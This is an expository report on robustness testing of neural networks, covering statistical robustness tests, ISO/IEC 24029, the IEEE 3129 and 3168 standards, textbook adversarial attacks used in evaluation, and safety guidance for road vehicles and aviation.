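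For a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% risk of a wrong pass, the test needs at most 64 rounds, and for 10⁻³⁰ it needs 167. Each round takes a few dozen runs of the network, so the test takes thousands of runs. Plain sampling would take more than 10³⁰ runs for the smaller probability. The 1% guarantee holds only if each new version is close to independent of the old ones. That independence depends in practice on how many random steps the program takes.

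Tit and colleagues compared their test with a formal verification tool on 225 questions about the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The test passed all 107 cases that the tool had proved, and it gave a result for six that the tool had left undecided. But it also passed nine cases in which the tool had found that the property did not hold, even though the critical probability was 10⁻⁵⁰. Violations in those cases take up so little of the input space that random noise would almost never hit one.

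On handwritten digits, they compared the test with DeepPoly, a fast method based on abstract interpretation:

| Largest change, as a share of the intensity range | Pictures that DeepPoly proved stable | Pictures that passed the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

DeepPoly certifies only stable pictures but fails to certify many of them, while the statistical test passes every stable picture and some unstable ones. The true share of stable pictures therefore lies between the two columns. An assessor who uses methods from both Part 2 and Part 3 can report this range, although at a change of 0.1 it is too wide to be of much use.

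The test also works on networks that are hard to verify. It took about half a minute for each of 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, 81% of the photographs passed for noise of up to 0.02 of the intensity range, and 59% passed for noise of up to 0.06.

ISO/IEC took the critical probability from this work but left out the significance level. The draft requires only that the violation probability be lower than the threshold, so an assessor could run a much shorter version of the test, with a 30% risk of a wrong pass, and report the same result. More recent research does report this risk. *BaB-prob* (2025), which checks whether a network keeps its margin with a set probability under random noise, reports a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all its decisions. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) also uses hypothesis tests,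 because approximate estimates can overlook critical failures and make a network look more robust than it is. A published Part 3 could require assessors to report the confidence level along with the result.

The 2021 test treats the network as a black box. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input.

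The draft puts two quite different measures in the same family. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers, and Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the output varies when the program randomly switches off parts of the network. ISO/IEC treats low entropy and low variation as signs of robustness, but adversarial examples often make a network very confident about a wrong answer. Neither measure gives the probability of a violation, so it is unclear how an assessor would apply the family's threshold to them.

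### Measures that only compare models

In the draft, a separability metric estimates how much an input has to change before the network changes its decision. Suppose the score for "lorry" is 2 points above the score for "car", and this lead shrinks by at most 40 points per unit of change in the picture. The decision can't change for any change in the picture smaller than 2/40, or 0.05.

The steepest slope near the picture, called the local Lipschitz constant, is hard to find. A program can estimate it by measuring the slope at many random points there and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. If the estimate is 40 but the true maximum is 80, the reported "lower bound" is 0.05, twice the safe distance of 0.025.

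Webb and colleagues criticise an early statistical method because its lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example was often higher than a known upper bound. In those cases, someone had already found an adversarial example closer than the lower bound.

ISO/IEC therefore recommends using such metrics to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. Even a comparison could rank two suppliers in the wrong order, since the error may be much larger for one network than for another.

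Curvature analysis relies on the manifold assumption, the idea that real data such as photographs lie close to a curved surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. ISO/IEC reasons that variation in the input affects the network less when the output surface is simpler and flatter. The draft limits this argument to cases where the assumption is valid, and again recommends using the result only to compare models. The assessor also has to check accuracy, because a network that gives the same output for every picture has no curvature.

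A toll operator could use either measure to choose between two designs early on, but would still need one of the other three families to decide whether the chosen network is good enough.

### Measuring adversarial robustness

The draft's last clause is about attacks. ISO/IEC suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. For *n* pictures *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*, and a limit ε on the change to each colour value, the rate is:

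*E*(ε) = (number of pictures for which *f(x′ᵢ)* ≠ *yᵢ*) / *n*

Here *x′ᵢ* is the altered picture the attack produces from *xᵢ*, with every colour value within ε of the original. If a network gets 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong before the attack and the attack makes it get another 400 wrong, the rate is 45%. Some testers count only the pictures the network originally got right, which would give 400 out of 950, or 42%. The draft doesn't specify which method to use.

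Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced, is the usual way to find the altered pictures. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer. Training changes the weights to make the loss smaller. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to make the loss larger. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for each step, which in slightly simpler notation is:

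*xᵗ⁺¹* = Π( *xᵗ* + α · sign(∇*J*(*xᵗ*, *y*)) )

*J* is the loss, and its gradient ∇*J* shows for each colour value whether raising it would increase the loss. The program uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value up or down by the step size α. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and may change by at most 4, and the step size is 1. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 124 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. The program does this for all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture at once. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the projection can also enforce other constraints that keep the picture valid, and that the attacker finally uses the change that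 produced the largest loss.

The fast gradient sign method, which ISO/IEC also lists, takes a single large step. It is quicker than projected gradient descent (PGD) but finds fewer adversarial examples, because the gradient can change direction along the way. PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step, and testers often run it from several random starting points in case one search gets stuck.

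PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the measured error rate is only a lower bound on the rate a better attack could achieve. The draft does not specify the size of the perturbation, the number of steps, the step size or the number of starting points. It also lists an interpretability technique among the ways to create perturbations, which is puzzling because such techniques are used to study how networks arrive at their outputs and are not an established method of attack.

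The clause contains no requirements, so two laboratories could attack the same network under the draft, one with a single step and the other with 100 steps from ten starting points, and report very different error rates. A buyer who wants to compare suppliers should specify the attack and all its settings in the tender, or have one laboratory test all the networks in the same way.

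## How does guidance for one kind of service differ from general guidance?

The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 leaves the choice of attack and its settings open, but a document about one kind of service can be more specific. IEEE standard 3129 (2023) covers only image recognition services that customers reach through an API, for example to recognise faces, identify plants or find objects in a picture. IEEE's other robustness standard, 3168, covers language services.

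Guidance for one kind of service can still apply to many industries. *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 standards and classes 17 of them as "horizontal", meaning that they apply across industries. The image standard, which covers one kind of service, is among the 17, so a toll operator, a hospital and the maker of a gardening app would all follow the same text.

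### Three roles and four stages

The test requester asks for the evaluation, the tester carries it out, and the service provider runs the service. One organisation can have more than one role. Suppose the toll operator replaces its own network with a vehicle recognition service rented from a supplier. The operator could request a test from an independent laboratory before signing the contract. The supplier could also test the service itself before launch, and would then have all three roles.

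IEEE divides the evaluation into four stages:

1. *Planning.* The requester and the tester decide which service to test and how to access it, which pictures, corruptions and attacks to use, and how strong the corruptions and attacks should be.
2. *Corruption robustness.* The tester alters the pictures with programs that imitate fog, blur and so on, sends them to the service and records the answers.
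3. *Adversarial robustness.* The tester does the same with pictures altered by attacks.
4. *Report.* The tester writes up the results.

The tester doesn't need the network's weights but does need some help from the provider. The standard requires the tester to find out which labels the service uses and label the test pictures in the same way. If the service distinguishes vans from minibuses and the tester doesn't, some correct answers will count as errors. A customer therefore can't fully follow the standard if the provider keeps its list of labels secret. An outside laboratory would normally also get the provider's permission, which is sensible because a test with thousands of adversarial pictures looks just like a real attack.

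IEEE recommends at least 10,000 clean pictures, while the Part 3 draft sets no minimum. The pictures can come from a public collection, the web, or the archives of the tester or the requester. With 10,000 pictures, a score near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. But 10,000 holiday photos from the web would give the toll operator a precise score for the wrong kind of picture, so it should use pictures from its own gates.

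The report has to name the service, the tester, the metrics, all the settings and the results. For each test, it also has to describe the source of the pictures, the corruption or attack, and the steps the tester took. The tester also gives the requester any other information needed to repeat the evaluation. This may be the most useful requirement in the standard, because the two parties choose so much themselves that a score means little without these details.

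### Where the corruptions come from

| Group | Examples in the image standard | In ImageNet-C? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson and impulse noise | Yes |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Yes |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Yes |
| Digital change | Contrast, geometric transformation, pixelation, compression | Yes, but with a different geometric change |
| Masking | A random part of the picture is hidden | No |
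| Style transfer | The picture is redrawn as a sketch, an oil painting, a Picasso or a Mondrian | No |

The first four groups come from ImageNet-C, the test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Some of the standard's descriptions, including the one for fog, match the paper's word for word. The main difference is that ImageNet-C's geometric change stretches or squeezes small regions of a picture, whereas the standard's examples shear, rotate or resize the whole picture.

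Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single figure for each network, but some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If *E₁* to *E₅* are a network's error rates at the five levels of severity and *A₁* to *A₅* are AlexNet's, the corruption error is:

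*CE* = (*E₁* + *E₂* + *E₃* + *E₄* + *E₅*) / (*A₁* + *A₂* + *A₃* + *A₄* + *A₅*)

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 215/375, or about 57%. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions.

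ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so ResNet-50's lead was much smaller on corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which first subtracts each network's errors on clean pictures. This measure showed almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but 34% more on compressed ones.

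The second test set, ImageNet-P, measures stability. It contains short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or slides to one side, and the tester counts how often the network's label changes between neighbouring frames. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps between frames, so three label changes give a "flip probability" of 10%. This test would suit the toll gate well because a vehicle moves past the camera.

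The image standard omits the AlexNet baseline, the flip probability and a rule on training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training a network on the test corruptions and ask those who do to disclose it. Earlier research had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network cope with others, so a good score on familiar corruptions can be misleading. A supplier that expects an IEEE evaluation can train its network with the same public programs that the laboratory will use, so the requester should at least ask whether it has done so.

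The annex that describes the corruptions also mistakenly advises testers to change a picture's brightness through the H channel of the HSV colour format, but H stands for hue. A laboratory that followed this advice would turn a red car green instead of making it darker.

### Five scores and ten pictures

IEEE recommends five scores. In the formulas below, the tester uses *m* pictures, *n* corruptions and *k* attacks. The value *cᵢ* is 1 if the service gets clean picture *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. The values *rᵢⱼ* and *aᵢⱼ* are defined the same way for picture *i* under corruption *j* and under attack *j*, respectively.

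| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Σᵢ *cᵢ* / *m* | Share of clean pictures that the service gets right |
| Robustness to corruption *j* | Σᵢ *rᵢⱼ* / *m* | Share it gets right under that corruption |
| Robustness to attack *j* | Σᵢ *aᵢⱼ* / *m* | Share it gets right under that attack |
| Worst-case robustness to corruptions | Σᵢ (*rᵢ₁* × *rᵢ₂* × … × *rᵢₙ*) / *m* | Share it gets right under every corruption |
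| Worst-case robustness to attacks | Σᵢ (*aᵢ₁* × *aᵢ₂* × … × *aᵢₖ*) / *m* | Share it gets right under every attack |

The tester calculates the second and third scores separately for each corruption or attack and then averages them. In the worst-case scores, a single wrong answer on a picture makes the product zero, so that picture adds nothing to the score.

Suppose the tester sends ten pictures and tries three corruptions, each of which causes errors on a different pair of pictures:

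| Pictures | Clean | Fog | Blur | Noise | Right under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| 3 and 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| 5 and 6 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| 7 to 10 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Score | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The average robustness is 80%, but the network gets only four of the ten pictures right under all three corruptions, so the worst-case robustness is 40%. If all three corruptions had caused errors on the same two pictures, both scores would be 80%.

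If the average over *n* corruptions is *R*, the worst-case score can be as low as 1 − *n*(1 − *R*), or zero if that is negative. It can't be higher than the score for the most damaging corruption. With 15 corruptions and an average of 95%, the worst-case score could be anywhere from 25% to 95%, so a buyer needs to see both the average and the worst-case score. Adding another corruption can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, so a supplier that tests more thoroughly may look worse.

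IEEE confusingly describes the worst-case scores as the "average capability" of the service under all corruptions or attacks, which sounds like the ordinary average. A contract should therefore cite the formula rather than this description.

The formulas also don't include severity. The standard recommends testing at several severities and requires the tester and the requester to agree on them, but it doesn't explain how to combine the results. One laboratory might report a separate score for each level. Another might treat 15 corruptions at five levels as 75 corruptions, so a picture would pass the worst-case test only if the service got all 75 versions right.

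For corruptions, the average is often the more useful score, because a vehicle drives through the gate once, in that day's weather. But the average gives every corruption the same weight. If the service gets 90% of vehicles right in fog and 60% in snow, the average is 75%. If fog is four times as common as snow at the gate, the service will get 84% right across foggy and snowy days. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness using real-world frequencies, although their benchmark also weights its 15 corruptions equally.

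An average over attacks can be very misleading. Suppose one strong attack leaves only 10% of answers correct and nine weak ones leave 90% each. The average is 82%, but an attacker would use the strong one. The worst-case score is at most 10%, which is much closer to what the toll operator would experience.

### What counts as a correct answer

Many services return several labels with a confidence for each, and IEEE lets the tester and the requester choose how to score the answer. They can accept only the label with the highest confidence, any of the top few, or any label above a set confidence. Suppose the service returns "van" with 55% and "lorry" with 45% for a picture of a lorry. The answer is wrong under the first rule, right under the second if the top two labels count, and right under the third only if the set confidence is below 45%.

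The toll depends on one label, so the operator should insist on a score that counts only the top label. If a supplier advertises a score based on the top five labels, its service may be much less accurate at picking the single correct label than that score implies.

A service that finds objects also returns a box around each one. To score a box, the tester divides the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If each box covers 100 square centimetres and they share 80, the total is 120 and the score is 67%. The box would pass if the minimum were 50% but fail if it were 75%. Testers score services that assign a class to every pixel in a similar way, averaging over the classes that matter to the requester.

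### Attacks through an interface

The attacks in the Part 3 draft mostly use the network's gradients, which an API doesn't reveal. IEEE describes two ways around this.

In a *transfer attack*, the tester alters pictures to fool a different model whose weights are available, then sends them to the service. This often works because networks trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. It works better if the pictures fool several substitute models at once. But the result depends on which substitutes the tester uses, and the standard doesn't specify them. If the substitutes have little in common with the service's model, most attacks will fail and the service will look robust even if it isn't.

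In a *query attack*, the tester learns from the service's outputs. If the service returns a confidence score for each label, the tester can make small changes to the picture and keep those that lower the score for the correct label. Square Attack does this with square patches at random positions. If the service returns only a label, the tester can use Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture that the service already mislabels. It moves this picture towards the original in small steps and keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong.

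The tester has to set a maximum number of queries for each picture, then report the share of attacks that succeed and the average number of queries. These figures help a provider decide how many requests to allow from one customer. If most attacks need 5,000 queries, a limit of 1,000 a day will slow an attacker down, though it won't stop a patient one with several accounts.

Query attacks can also make an evaluation expensive. Testing 10,000 pictures, both clean and with 15 corruptions at five severities, takes 760,000 requests, which cost €760 at one euro per thousand. A single query attack limited to 1,000 queries per picture could take ten million requests and cost €10,000, and the annex lists 16 such attacks. A small buyer would have to choose a few of them or get the supplier to waive its fees.

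### Language services

IEEE 3168 takes a similar approach to text. It distinguishes general corruptions, such as characters or words that are deleted, added or repeated accidentally or at random, from attacks that use adversarial characters, words or sentences. An attacker might replace a letter with one that looks the same, swap a word for a synonym or rephrase a sentence.

As IEEE (2024) points out, language models generally have discrete inputs. A pixel can change by an amount that nobody notices, but the smallest change to a text is a whole character. This makes some tests easier, because a tester can try every small change. A message of 50 letters has only 1,250 versions with one letter replaced. The number rises to 765,625 with two letters replaced and about 21 trillion with five, so the tester has to take a sample or search for the damaging versions.

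Changes to a text can also alter the correct answer. Adding fog to a photo of a lorry doesn't change the correct label, but deleting "not" from "I did not authorise this payment" reverses the meaning. A bank that tests a complaint-sorting service with random deletions should have someone read a sample of the altered complaints. Otherwise, it may count sensible answers to the altered complaints as failures.

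The language standard sorts perturbations into categories, specifies test cases for each category and defines metrics. The formulas are in the full text, which is 29 pages long and costs about €54. For a service that assigns each message to a category, the calculation can be as simple as in the image standard. If the bank's service sorts 920 of 1,000 complaints correctly, and 850 after the tester randomly deletes one character in twenty, its accuracy falls from 92% to 85%. Because the deletions are random, the tester should repeat the test a few times to see how much the result varies.

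This doesn't work for every language service, because some tasks have an almost infinite number of possible outputs, as IEEE notes. For translations, the tester needs human ratings or a measure of similarity. The standard therefore describes typical uses of language services and the test methods for each.

### How the two approaches compare

| Question | ISO/IEC 24029 series | IEEE 3129 |
|---|---|---|
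| Who chooses the perturbations? | The organisation, based on its domain of use | The requester and the tester, with a list to choose from |
| What access does the tester need? | Usually the weights for proofs; often only inputs and outputs for statistical tests | The API and the list of labels |
| Are scores comparable across products? | Only if the organisations agree on data, perturbations and measures | The formulas are the same, but the pictures and settings may differ |
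| Who sets the pass mark? | The organisation, which has to justify it under the Part 3 draft | Nobody, unless the parties agree on one |
| How fast does the text date? | Slowly, because it names few techniques | The formulas slowly, the list of attacks quickly |

The two approaches differ less in their choice of perturbations than their titles suggest. The image standard gives the parties a long list but doesn't require them to use any particular part of it. It applies only one corruption to each image, whereas the ISO/IEC Part 3 draft also requires tests of combinations.

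This freedom makes scores harder to compare. Suppose two suppliers both advertise an average robustness of 88% under IEEE 3129. One may have tested mild changes in brightness, contrast and compression, and the other fog, snow and frost at all five severities. The second service is probably much better, but a buyer could learn this only from the full reports. ImageNet-C, on which the standard is based, is stricter because everyone who uses it tests on the same files, but its 1,000 categories rarely match the labels of a commercial service.

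No published evaluation under either IEEE standard has turned up, and the OECD's catalogue of AI tools listed no use cases for IEEE 3129 in June 2026. Companies may well use the standards privately, since the report goes to the requester and nobody has to publish it. Until some companies publish their results, it remains unknown whether two laboratories would get similar scores for the same service.

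The general guidance is stricter about the pass mark, because the Part 3 draft requires a threshold and a reason for it. IEEE 3129 states that a service "shall demonstrate the ability to maintain its performance" against corruptions and attacks, but gives no figure. A service whose accuracy falls from 95% to 30% in fog can therefore still have a complete and correct report, and its supplier can truthfully advertise that a laboratory evaluated it under the standard.

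The annex to the image standard lists 28 attacks, and the newest reference for any of them is from 2021. The entry for the fast adaptive boundary attack describes a different attack. The annex isn't binding, so testers can add newer attacks, but a supplier could cite the list to refuse them. IEEE doesn't have to review the standard until 2033. IEEE (2024), a correction sheet for the language standard, adds 15 contributors' names and doesn't change the method.

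### The case for each

Specific guidance saves work for a small company that has never tested an image service. It provides a list of corruptions, a minimum number of pictures and five formulas, and the company can find the necessary programs online. With the 24029 series, the company would first have to decide most of these things itself. Stefanidou and colleagues argue that diverse evaluation methods often lead to inconsistent reporting and that standard metrics would make results more credible, but they also warn that excessive standardisation could stifle innovation.

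Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a separate list of tests for each task in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. They looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models usable for many tasks. About 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for 33%, was consistent performance on several data sets. The researchers consider this weak evidence because nobody knows how those data sets are related. Only about 6% had tests on deliberately shifted data.

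Xian and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps customers buy over-the-counter medicine. Its tests would cover typing errors, missing patient information, dangerous combinations of drugs, questions about drugs that don't exist and conversations of up to 12 turns. Their other examples include a program that drafts reports from MRI scans, which they would test on data from the four largest makers of scanners. Tests that randomly change characters or pixels would miss most of these problems. Xian and colleagues also argue that many technical tests cover a much broader range of changes than a model is likely to meet.

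That argument is convincing for ordinary errors but weaker for attacks, because attackers look for changes the designers thought unlikely. The example lists also don't specify how often the chatbot has to be right, so there is still no pass mark.

By this measure, IEEE 3129 is still too general for the toll gate. It includes the styles of Picasso and Mondrian but not low sun, spray from other vehicles or a car with a roof box. The operator is more likely to think of these cases if it follows the general guidance and starts from its domain of use. General guidance also applies to networks that no specific standard covers, such as one that predicts electricity demand.

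The toll operator could combine the two in its tender. It could describe its domain and list its own perturbations, as ISO/IEC requires, then ask for the scores in the image standard. For example, it might specify 10,000 pictures from its own gates, with fog, snow and a dirty lens at three severities each, and count only the label with the highest confidence. It could treat each of the nine combinations as a separate condition and require an average score of at least 95% and a worst-case score of at least 85%. It would have to add a test of fog and darkness together, because the image standard doesn't include one.

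## What do safety-critical industries ask for?

A wrong label at the toll gate costs a driver a few euros, but the same kind of error by a neural network in a car, aircraft, medical device or factory machine can injure or kill someone. Makers of these products have to convince someone, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that the whole product is safe, and a robustness score is only part of the evidence they present.

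Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim might be that a car's emergency brake creates no unreasonable risk for pedestrians. Engineers split this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence, such as that the network detects at least 98% of pedestrians in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. A test report can support that claim, but the engineers also have to justify the 98% and explain what happens in heavier rain. If the system switches itself off and warns the driver, they need evidence that it detects the rain in time.

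### Road vehicles: with and without a fault

Car makers already work with two safety standards that are not specific to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. These ratings determine a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when the network doesn't recognise a pedestrian behind an umbrella even though the camera works and the program has no bugs.

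ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), connects ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for vehicles that contain AI. It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as causes of dangerous behaviour. The umbrella example is an output insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. A mistake in the program that prepares the camera images would be a systematic error, and a memory chip flipping one bit of a weight would be a random hardware error. ISO 26262 covers both.

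The new document describes properties that a manufacturer can use to build what ISO calls a "convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, so engineers still have to find robustness tests elsewhere, for example in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The August 2024 ISO draft has a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design, but each project has to choose its own values.

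ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document ISO can publish quickly when an industry needs one. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication. The 2024 edition stays in force until a new one replaces it, but suppliers signing long contracts now should expect the text to change.

### From an operating environment to a test

Vehicle engineers describe where a system is meant to work in an operational design domain (ODD). It resembles the domain of use in the ISO/IEC series, except that it describes the world (roads, weather, speeds) and not the inputs. Somebody therefore has to work out what each condition does to the picture. For an emergency brake, part of the result might look like this:

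| Condition in the ODD | What it does to the picture | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rain up to 10 mm an hour | Drops blur parts of it, and wet roads reflect lights | Synthetic rain, plus recordings from real rain |
| Streets with lamps at night | Dark clothes blend into the background | Lower brightness and more sensor noise, then a track test with dummies |
| Sun just above the horizon | Glare hides part of the road | Recordings at sunrise and sunset |
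| Camera mounted up to one degree off level | The whole picture tilts | Rotation through the full range, perhaps with a proof |

The environment can also change how well the network has to perform. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres a second. If the system needs half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car stops after:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 19 metres

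On a wet road the brakes might slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, and the stopping distance grows to about 26 metres. The network then has to recognise a child from further away, where the child looks smaller. With a typical camera, a child 1.2 metres tall might be 63 pixels high at 19 metres but only 46 at 26 metres. A laboratory that only adds synthetic rain to the pictures from its dry test would make the rain test too easy.

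The engineers also have to decide what counts as one test case. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 15 in half a second. If the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of pictures and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 15 is 10⁻¹⁵. But a drop of water on the lens or a pedestrian's dark coat can affect all 15 pictures, so the real chance could be close to 10%. In a safety case, each whole approach to a pedestrian should therefore count as one test case, because the share of correct pictures is a poor measure of how often the car fails to brake.

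ISO 21448 also calls for manufacturers to look for dangers they have not already listed, for example by driving prototypes on public roads. A drive might reveal that a prototype brakes for a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van.

### Aviation: assuring the learning

Aircraft makers have long relied on the software development process as evidence of safety. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, they trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests have exercised the code. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* why this fails for neural networks. The program that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a few inputs can exercise all of it. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, because no engineer chose it.

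EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls its alternative *learning assurance*. It extends development assurance to the data and the training. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, describes the process as W-shaped. Conventional software development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V for the network:

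1. The applicant defines the requirements and the operational design domain.
2. It collects, labels and checks the data against that domain.
3. It trains the network and verifies the trained model.
4. It converts the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, and verifies that version too.
5. It checks independently that the data and the learning were adequate, then tests the network as part of the whole system.

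The two middle steps matter most for robustness. In its concept paper, Issue 2, EASA asks for evidence about two kinds of stability.

The *stability of the learning algorithm* is how similarly the networks perform when developers repeat the training with small changes, such as replacing some of the pictures, correcting a few labels or starting from different random weights. Suppose ten such runs all give networks that are about 97% accurate in clear air, but their accuracy in fog ranges from 84% to 95%. The training is then unstable with regard to fog, even if the best of the ten networks passes its test.

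The *stability of the trained model* concerns a finished network whose weights no longer change, and is the property that ISO/IEC calls stability.

Only one network will fly, but the other nine matter if that network might change. Airlines keep equipment for decades, and the maker will probably retrain the network when it finds a mistake in the data. If the training is unstable, the evidence for the old network is weak evidence for the new one.

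EASA also asks for a test of robustness in adverse conditions, and here the vocabulary differs from ISO/IEC's. Cofer separates three properties:

| Term in aviation | Inputs in question | Example for a network that finds runways |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | New inputs between those in the training data | An ordinary runway that it has never seen |
| Stability | Small changes around known inputs | The same picture with a little sensor noise |
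| Robustness | Inputs near the edge of the ODD | The lowest permitted visibility |

All three would count as robustness under ISO/IEC's broad definition. A supplier who has tested a network with sensor noise could truthfully tell a car maker that the network is robust, but an aviation engineer would call the same result stability and also ask for a test of what aviation calls robustness.

### How much evidence an applicant needs

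EASA (2026) wants the effort spent on assessing a system to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities distinguishes four levels of AI, from systems that analyse information without any link to decisions (Level 0) to advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). How people use the output also matters. A network that looks for dents in an aircraft may need no qualification if an inspector independently checks the whole surface, but it does need qualification if the inspector looks only where the network has found something.

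In 2023, Cofer, of the aerospace company Collins, proposed starting with two groups of networks. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, makers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical functions, they could use networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs and justify them with proofs or extremely dense test data. He excluded image-processing networks from the second group because nobody could yet verify them to that standard. Verification programs have improved since, but they still mostly handle tiny changes to images, so his exclusion remains sensible for the most critical functions.

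The MLEAP project tested methods on three aviation tasks and set targets for two of them. A system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions should get no more than 10% of words wrong, regardless of noise, accent and speed of speech. A system that finds damage on aircraft should reach 95% accuracy. In the third task, collision avoidance for drones, the network should reproduce an existing table of advice.

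The transcription target is a good research goal but would be a poor safety target. If each word has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 35% of ten-word instructions contain no mistakes. Words also differ in importance. A missing "please" is harmless, while a wrong digit in an altitude could put two aircraft at the same height. A safety case would need a separate error limit for numbers and call signs.

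MLEAP also looked for ways to check whether a data set covers the operating domain. It identified more than 15 factors that influence coverage, but no method it tested could isolate even some of them, and experts still had to interpret the results. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, whose head edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so the project and the standards are likely to contain similar ideas.

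### Which aviation rules are final?

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance, not law. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 automation.

EASA is developing the actual rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act and hopes to extend it to other areas of aviation later. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area. The specifications were still a proposal when EASA described them to other authorities in September 2026.

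The aviation industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee, set up in 2019, of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. SAE calls the standard ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information. An applicant who needs approval before the standard is published will have to agree on the evidence with the authority case by case.

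### A worked case: how long will a bearing last?

Collins and EASA tried out formal methods on a real neural network product in a project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from a series of measurements that indicate wear. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace the bearing.

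Because the network returns a number and not a label, requiring exactly the same output after every small change would make no sense. If *f(x)* is the estimated life for the measurements *x*, a workable stability requirement is:

|*f(x′)* − *f(x)*| ≤ *d* for every *x′* such that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *pᵢ* for every measurement *i*

Here *pᵢ* is the permitted change in each measurement, which is zero for measurements that stay fixed, and *d* is the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Suppose a bearing has an estimated 200 flight hours left and *d* is 10 hours. The network meets the requirement for this bearing if no permitted change moves the estimate below 190 or above 210.

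The second property is monotonicity, which means that the estimated remaining life should not increase when an indicator of wear rises steadily. Image classifiers rarely have such a requirement, because brighter pixels don't change whether an object is a lorry. For a bearing, engineers know which way the estimate should move, so they can check for monotonicity without knowing the true remaining life.

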